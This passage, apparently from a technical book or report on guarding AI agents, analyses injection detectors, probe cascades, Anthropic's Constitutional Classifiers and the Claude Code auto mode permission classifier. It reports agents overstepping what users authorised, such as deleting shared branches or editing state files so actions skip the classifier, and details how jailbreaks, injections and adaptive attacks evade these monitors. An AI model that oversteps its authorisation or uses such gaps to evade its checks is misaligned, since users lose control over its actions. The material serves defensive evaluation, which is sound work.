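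Two classifiers that learn from the same data are likely to make overlapping errors, because they can pick up the same shortcuts. If both treat "ignore" as a sign of attack, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. Le and Goh (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, found only modest gains from pooling several LLM judges. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reported a more encouraging result, with only 23 per cent of errors overlapping between two different families of model. But two independent models that each erred on 10 per cent of items would share only about 5 per cent of their combined errors, so even 23 per cent may reflect substantial correlation.

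Adaptive attackers break the independence between detectors in another way. If either detector can block a text on its own, the attacker searches for a text that passes both, and the 1 per cent miss rate for ordinary attacks does not predict how long that search will take. Requiring both flags is easier to beat, because evading the weaker detector is enough.

### A cascade, step by step

A cascade runs the cheap classifier first and sends only the items it flags to the expensive one. The developer gives the cheap classifier a low threshold so that it misses few attacks. This causes many false alarms, but the harness only holds flagged items until the expensive classifier clears or blocks them.

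Suppose the first check catches 98 per cent of injections and flags 10 per cent of harmless items. It escalates about 10,000 of the 100,000 tool results to the second check. If the second check catches 95 per cent of the injections it receives and flags 1 per cent of the harmless items, the cascade catches 9.3 of the 10 injections and raises 100 false alarms. The second check has to achieve that 1 per cent on harmless items that the first check has already flagged, which is harder than on ordinary traffic.

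The average cost per item is

c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of items escalated. If the second check costs 50 times as much as the first, the cascade costs 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 6 units per item, compared with 50 for running the second check on everything.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a cascade of two models on injections in legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, read every document, and a frontier model reviewed the ones it flagged. The second review removed every false alarm in the test without lowering Haiku's 90 per cent recall, and the cascade cost 6.5 times less than running Claude Opus 4.8 on everything. Ignoring flags when Haiku was less than 95 per cent confident worked less well, with a recall of 84.4 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.53 per cent. On a set of harmless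 control texts, the 95 per cent threshold flagged 65 per cent, while the cascade flagged none.

An attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the judge, so the recall of the whole cascade can't exceed the small classifier's recall.

### Reading the model's activations

The first check can use even less compute if it reuses what the guarded model has already computed. A language model turns each token of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. A probe, the kind of small classifier that Fomin tested, takes these activations as input. The simplest version, a linear probe, bases its score on a single weighted sum of them.

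*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses probes to guard its Claude models. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token.

Their probe scores an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 0.5. The researchers therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss most heavily where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe then received little penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm.

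On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the best probe let through about 1.4 per cent of attacks. It beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and came close to the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers.

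The probe and the larger classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than the two separate classifiers did, although all three were trained on largely the same exchanges. Using different inputs can therefore reduce shared errors even when the training data are shared. The researchers chose the weights for the averages on the test data, which inflates the results, but weighting the probe and classifier equally worked almost as well.

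Probes can fail badly on long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Google's models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of attacks placed among very long passages of code, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. Another probe, which used the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed only 3 per cent of the long ones. It still missed 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, twice the miss rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

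Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds, which allows items with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends only those in between to a judge. When the probe passed about 8 per cent of items to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could outperform Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers add that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

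A probe's decision is also hard to explain to a user or an auditor. According to *GateWatch* (2026), accurate probes base each decision on so many activations that nobody can extract a readable rule from them.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's probes belong to a line of guards called Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) presented the first version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier scored each new token and could stop an answer partway through.

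To create training data, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics in plain language. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on each topic. The researchers then added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added new attacks generated by a model and harmless queries from contractors. A developer can then cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

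The best-known results come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. There were ten questions and prizes of up to $15,000, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so its resistance to attack is poor evidence that a guard people could use would resist attack as well.

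The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this rise was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74 per cent, so the small rise in refusals depends partly on the second version's narrower coverage.

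Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. They used Anthropic's list prices and the average length of real conversations, about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Nearly all of the extra cost therefore came from reading the input a second time.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Some 339 people took part. In the last two days, four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says that instant grading of the answers helped the attackers, and that on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

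### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that separate input and output classifiers both missed attacks that looked harmless out of context. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier did not put together. Others had the model disguise its answer, and the output classifier did not see the question that explained the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This required 50 per cent more computation, which they then reduced by using cascades.

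An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares four systems, with costs scaled so that the original pair is 100.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses | Red-team queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
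| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software. Escalation itself saved only a factor of about 1.8, because the first-stage classifier had to read everything and used a third as much compute as the second. Replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe cut the compute for the first check to almost nothing.

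In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on those exchanges depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, 55 per cent from the probe and 45 per cent from the classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1 per cent to computation if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0.

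Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system gives verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, so it cleared about 99 per cent of what the probe had escalated. Anthropic describes this as a rate on harmless queries and as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, but the paper's figure includes all flagged queries, even any that were harmful. The drop is measured from the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 sample, which involved different traffic and a different constitution. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent that the older design refused in production. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

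The falling rates are also weaker evidence of greater robustness than they appear, because the counts are so small. If attacks on the final system were as likely to succeed as attacks on the original pair, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The guarded models, the prizes and some of the questions also changed between the tests.

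No red-teamer in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the programme found some for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) later reported a successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that took 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the final system faced in Anthropic's test.

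Anthropic built these guards, chose the questions, graded the answers and measured refusals on traffic that outsiders can't inspect. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked some versions, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own programme.

### What carries over to agents

The savings from a cascade should carry over to agents, since most of what an agent reads is also harmless. The natural counterpart to the exchange classifier is a guard that judges each tool call together with the user's request. It is much less clear that an agent's guard could reach similar error rates.

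A constitution can list instructions for making a nerve agent because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. The online shop's refund is harmful only if the employee did not authorise it, which no list of topics can capture. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a low-compute first check that looks for high-risk topics such as biology, but an unauthorised payment has no distinct topic for such a check to detect.

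A cheap first check saves little if it lacks the information to separate authorised calls from unauthorised ones. Both kinds then get similar scores, so the check must escalate about 95 per cent of all calls to the expensive judge to catch 95 per cent of the bad ones. A developer can instead escalate calls according to the damage they could do, for example by sending every payment to the judge but no order lookups. Anthropic's two-stage permission classifier for Claude Code also has to determine what the user authorised.

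*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a cascade for tool calls that checks authorisation only at its last stage. A first judge reads the call and up to 500 characters of context about the task, then rates the call safe, unsafe or uncertain. Only uncertain calls go to a second prompt, which checks whether the user's intent or an injection caused the call. If the first judge rates a fraudulent refund as safe, the cascade never checks whether the user intended it.

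A probe might help here, because the agent's model has read both the employee's request and the customer's letter, and its activations may reflect whether the two conflict. But Fomin's probe missed about a third of indirect injections from unfamiliar datasets, a much weaker result than Anthropic's on weapons questions. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a developer who uses a model through an online service has to rely on the provider to run a probe.

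The red-teaming results also use a measure of success that doesn't suit agents. An attack that got answers to five of the eight weapons questions did not count as a serious weakness, but someone trying to steal a refund through an agent needs to succeed only once. Disguising a request also tends to make the model less capable. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent and 49 per cent respectively. This loss of accuracy is an obstacle for someone who needs reliable instructions for a long chemical process, but a much smaller one for someone who needs the agent to make a single payment.

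## Judging an agent's actions: the permission classifier in Claude Code

A prompt injection can look like an ordinary work request, and an agent can do damage even when nobody has attacked it. A guardrail that judges the agent's actions covers both cases, because deleting the wrong files does the same harm whatever the cause. Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, on this principle. A classifier approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve one by one.

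Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may understand the task but go further than the user wanted, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of these. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An injection detector would not have caught this, because the agent was not following injected instructions.

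Judging actions also gives an attacker fewer ways to hide an attack. An attacker can word an injection in countless ways, but to steal a file they must get the agent to send it somewhere. But the same upload command can send routine diagnostics or stolen data, as in Yang's tests, so the classifier has to work out what the user authorised.

### Which actions skip the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, then lets through read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. Skipping the classifier saves time and computation, and Anthropic argues that users can review project edits afterwards because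 version control records them.

Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as a rule that approves every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrower allow rules stay in force. Edits to "protected paths" go to the classifier even inside the project. These paths contain the repository's internal records, the scripts that run when a shell starts, and Claude Code's own settings. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something such as the user's whole home directory, it bypasses the classifier and asks the user, and it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

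### One prompt, two stages

The classifier is an LLM judge that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Its prompt explains how to work out what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Customers can edit three parts of the prompt: a description of the systems they trust, a list of things to block, and a list of exceptions. At launch, the classifier trusted only the repository the user was working in and had more than 20 block rules, covering actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and skipping code review. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect instead of its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents.

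In the first stage, a fast filter, the model receives the prompt with a final instruction to err on the side of blocking, and outputs a single token for yes or no. If it does not flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the same model receives the same prompt, but with a final instruction to reason in writing before giving a verdict. Because only the ending differs, the system can reuse almost all of the computation from the first stage.

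This is a cascade, but the fast filter has the same information as the second stage, including the user's request.

#### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because an agent might argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. Claude Code also removes tool results, where injections usually enter. For example, an agent might read a file with instructions to send the project's passwords to a web address, then try to send them. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still judge that the user did not ask for this.

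Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested. This fits Ray's argument about information.

The classifier does not see tool results, so if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made up its number. Anthropic has since added some context back. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result.

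The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This file is often stored in the project, so whoever wrote the project can use it to pass text to the classifier. Claude Code does ignore any classifier settings stored in the project folder, since a stranger's repository could otherwise include its own list of exceptions.

#### What counts as permission

The classifier blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, whatever the user says. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can lift most other blocks with a specific instruction. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's recorded history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Each approval covers one action unless the user says it should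 last.

When a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. It finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation at every check, so one can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

The classifier gives great weight to the user's instructions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, tested auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic does not offer it separately. The study found that auto mode allowed only some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, but allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's input. If a user pastes in text from an attacker, auto mode may therefore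 treat that text as having the user's authority.

### The scan of tool results

The classifier doesn't read tool results, but the agent does, so an injection in one can mislead the agent and shape its next call. A separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans each result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request. Because the agent still receives the text, a false alarm does much less harm than it would if the harness removed the text or stopped the run. However, the agent may still follow an injection that the probe has correctly flagged.

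An attack has to get past both layers, which Anthropic considers significantly harder than getting past one. Anthropic published no error rates for the probe in March, so outsiders can't work out how much protection it adds. Both layers may also miss the same attack. An injection that resembles normal project documentation is less likely to trigger the probe, and the action it requests is more likely to look like part of the user's task.

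### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At launch, it ended the run if no user was present. According to the current documentation, the agent in such a run now continues without carrying out the blocked action.

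Because the agent can continue after a block, most false alarms lead only to one more attempt. However, an agent with a bad plan also gets several chances. If the classifier missed each dangerous action with a probability of 17 per cent, and its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower for near-identical commands, because they tend to get the same verdict. A well-behaved agent will also often choose something safer.

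If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. This avoids the kind of danger in the web-shop experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where payments could go unreviewed, but it also stops legitimate work when the classifier is overloaded or broken.

Auto mode also covers hand-offs between agents. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It then checks each of the sub-agent's actions as usual and reviews the whole record at the end. If this final review flags a problem, the only result is a warning added to the sub-agent's report.

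### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions. The first column of figures comes from real tool calls by its employees. The overreaching actions come from sessions in which an employee refused them or somebody flagged them later. The data thefts are artificial, and many are disguised.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data thefts |
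|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40. It can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it cannot catch overreaching actions that the filter missed. It also mistakenly cleared about five of the 52 overreaching actions. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare such actions are. If one call in 1,000 is an overreach, a batch of 10,000 calls contains ten, and the reasoning stage removes about 800 false alarms while letting through about one more overreach.

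The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it corresponds to only nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent. The 6.6 per cent figure does not correspond to a whole number out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The result may also look too good because Anthropic could include only overreaches that someone had noticed, and a classifier may well miss the same subtle cases that people do.

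The false positive rate is based on a much larger sample, but it comes from one company whose staff know the product well. Anthropic does not state whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among the calls the classifier judged is higher than 0.4 per cent.

#### Why the misses are about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, the user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) without mentioning a force-push, or might have approved a similar action earlier. The classifier treated this as approval without checking whether it covered everything the action would affect.

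The reasoning stage probably misses more than the fast filter because the filter's instruction favours blocking when in doubt, while the reasoning stage can look for signs of consent and accept weak ones. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. It therefore advises against replacing careful review with auto mode on critical systems.

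### A test with ambiguous requests

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in which the user's general aim is clear but the scope or risk of the action is not. Machine Heart's news report on the work, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, describes four kinds of task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. For each, the researchers varied how specific the request was, how many things the action could affect, and whether the environment was low-risk or shared and important.

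The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled each action as authorised or not, and people verified the labels. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the unauthorised actions, with a confidence interval from 73.8 to 87.4 per cent. The reported totals and rates imply this breakdown:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
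|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The classifier never received 93 of the actions, or 36.8 per cent, because they were edits to project files. Such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Auto mode's miss rate was highest in the task of deleting build files, at 92.9 per cent of unauthorised actions. The expected command-line tool was often unavailable, so the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state and got the same result. How often this happens in real work depends on how much of a system an agent can change by editing project files.

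The results for the 160 actions that the classifier did judge are more worrying for the method, because blocking actions at random would have done about as well. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions, a false positive rate of 31.9 per cent, and only 27 of the 91 unauthorised ones, or 29.7 per cent.

The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. Auto mode missed 94.4 per cent of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, and 77.6 per cent when it concerned the broadest group. Its false positive rate rose from 9.2 per cent in low-risk environments to 34.8 per cent in important shared ones. Extra caution makes sense where mistakes do more harm, but it does not help the classifier notice when a user asks for one job to be cancelled and the agent cancels the one next to it.

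#### Why 81 and 17 per cent can both be right

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests use different kinds of action. Anthropic's 52 examples were actions from ordinary work that had seemed wrong to someone. AmPermBench's tasks are designed to place authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and leave the request vague. The benchmark also counts every unauthorised file edit that skips the classifier as a miss.

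A particular user's miss rate therefore depends on what share of the agent's overreaching actions come from ambiguous requests, so neither figure applies directly. If a tenth came from requests as ambiguous as these, and the rest resembled Anthropic's examples, auto mode would miss about 23 per cent overall. If half came from such requests, it would miss 49 per cent. A user can lower the rate by naming the exact branch or job in the request, so that the classifier can compare the action with it.

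Anthropic has changed auto mode since April, so the 81 per cent may no longer apply. Ordinary project edits still skip the classifier, but the classifier's block rules now cover saving or publishing a change that would leak secrets when the code runs. It can therefore catch some harmful edits at that later step, but not those that take effect immediately, as in the benchmark.

### When the permission is written down

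AmPermBench does not show whether language models are bad at applying permissions or only at inferring them from vague requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gave guards the permission in writing, but did not test auto mode.

Each of their 50 scenarios has one fixed operation, such as a refund, and four sets of evidence. Two sets authorise the operation and two do not, perhaps because someone has withdrawn an earlier permission, so a guard that always blocks or always allows is right only half the time. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186 of them. The researchers used 40 scenarios for the main test, which gave 80 authorised and 80 forbidden cases.

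Two of the eight guards, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. Qwen3.5-27B is a general model with 27 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI model that applies a policy the developer supplies. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content rather than missing permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

The two perfect scores suggest that the harder part of auto mode's job is deciding what the user has permitted. In this study, a guard received the policy and the relevant evidence together, while the classifier in Claude Code has to find the evidence in a long conversation and decide whether a phrase like "clean up" counts as permission. The models and operations also differ, so the comparison is loose.

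Jing and colleagues also used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide access from formal rules. The systems supplied the correct answers. The last two rows show results when two guards both had to approve a request.

| Guard | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Authorised requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
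| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to the larger Qwen model prevented one wrong approval but blocked another 171 authorised requests. That might be acceptable for transfers of millions, but it would be unreasonable for access to expense reports. Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one was a much better trade-off, as it prevented 260 wrong approvals and blocked eight more authorised requests. An organisation that already has formal rules like these can also use the rule engine alone, without a language model.

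#### Blocks without a judgment

Some guards in the study blocked operations only because their output was unusable. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a verdict with structured reasons, between 117 and 124 of its 160 answers had the wrong format, and each of these blocked the operation. Forcing the model's output into the required format fixed this completely.

In one run, the guard allowed no forbidden operations with or without the fix, so the two versions would have scored the same on a test that counted only successful attacks. But the guard allowed 71 of the 80 authorised operations with the fix and only 10 without it. Without the fix, 58 of the 80 forbidden operations failed because of the format, not because the model had judged them forbidden.

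Compared with asking for a bare verdict, the fixed format usually led the guard to allow some authorised requests it had blocked, but also to block some it had allowed. The guard could therefore allow more authorised requests overall while blocking an operation that a business needs every day. Jing and colleagues recommend listing such operations in advance and checking that a new version of the guard still allows each one.

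### Compared with habitual approval

Auto mode replaces a person who clicks "approve", so it makes sense to compare it with that person as well as with a perfect reviewer. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent in August and took this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

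A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach and not because they think it is dangerous.

Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. The reported counts give this table:

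| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second check by these testers would have added little to auto mode, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that it allowed. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

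The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on a real product might pay more attention. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment did not test the classifier on ambiguous cases, where it does worst. Nor did it measure how often auto mode or the testers stopped harmless commands. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard, but it does not show how auto mode compares with someone who reads each command.

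Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may use different modes for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious harm is in either mode.

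### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests the safety of AI systems, attack the classifier for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught.

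This is better evidence than a retest on the shared attacks, because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to the hidden ones. The reported miss rate, which fell from 12 to 7 per cent, combines both sets, so tuning may account for part of the drop. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the stronger version, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from blocking more actions.

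Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injection. The test compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose Auto-review mode also reviews actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs ran 72 hidden scenarios ten times each, with goals such as stealing data or committing fraud.

| | Attack success, no permission checks | Attack success, automatic review |
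|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with three recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded with auto mode, but this is little evidence of its effect because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Auto-review had far more successful attacks to prevent and reduced them by more than two thirds. The difference between the two results therefore mostly reflects how well the models resisted the attacks on their own. The true success rate with auto mode could also be as high as 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent, and higher because they repeat only 72 scenarios.

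Trajectory Labs also used a fixed set of attacks, which it had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against either product's reviewer. It used its own browser connection for both agents, without the protections in the companies' browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure for Codex may already be out of date.

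Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is a better solution. He points out that it still allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. He worries more about injections than accidental damage, and asks for more independent evidence on them. In his example, a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. The classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote, because the text appears in an earlier tool call, but when the agent runs a program that somebody else wrote, the command may give only its name.

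Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80 per cent success rate for an attack on auto mode. In the attack, the agent ran downloaded code without noticing everything the code would load.

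## How allow and block lists match, and why they go out of date

Auto mode's classifier has to infer what a user wanted, and an ambiguous request or misleading text can make it infer wrongly. A fixed list requires no inference, because the harness only compares an action with written entries. The list fails when an entry's wording doesn't correspond to what the action does. Such errors tend to become more common as tools, websites and attacks change while the list stays the same.

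### What an entry covers

Lists for agents contain several kinds of entry. Phrase entries, such as wording common in known injections, apply to the text an agent reads. Tool names apply to every call to a tool, and command patterns apply to the commands an agent runs in a shell. Domain entries cover websites, and tool server entries cover some or all of the tools a supplier offers through that server.

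Claude Code uses most of these, and Anthropic documents how it matches them. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule. For example, someone who denies all of Amazon's cloud commands cannot use an allow rule to make an exception for the one that lists stored files.

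#### A command rule

Suppose a user's only rule is the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)`. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, `npm test` runs the tests of a JavaScript project, and the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code first splits a proposed command wherever an operator joins two commands, such as `&&`, which runs the second command if the first succeeds. It then removes certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which limits how long another command may run. Finally, it compares each part with the rule. In the mode that asks about anything no rule covers, the results are:

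| Proposed command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | The rule also matches with nothing after `test` |
| `npm test login` | Runs | The asterisk matches `login` |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Runs | Claude Code removes the wrapper first |
| `git status && npm test` | Runs | `git status` only reads, and the rule covers the rest |
| `npm test && npm publish` | Asks | No rule allows the second part |
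| `npm run test` | Asks | The text differs, although the effect is the same |

Small details, such as a space, can change which commands an entry matches. The pattern `ls *` matches the command that lists files, but not `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. Without the space, `ls*` matches both.

#### A domain rule

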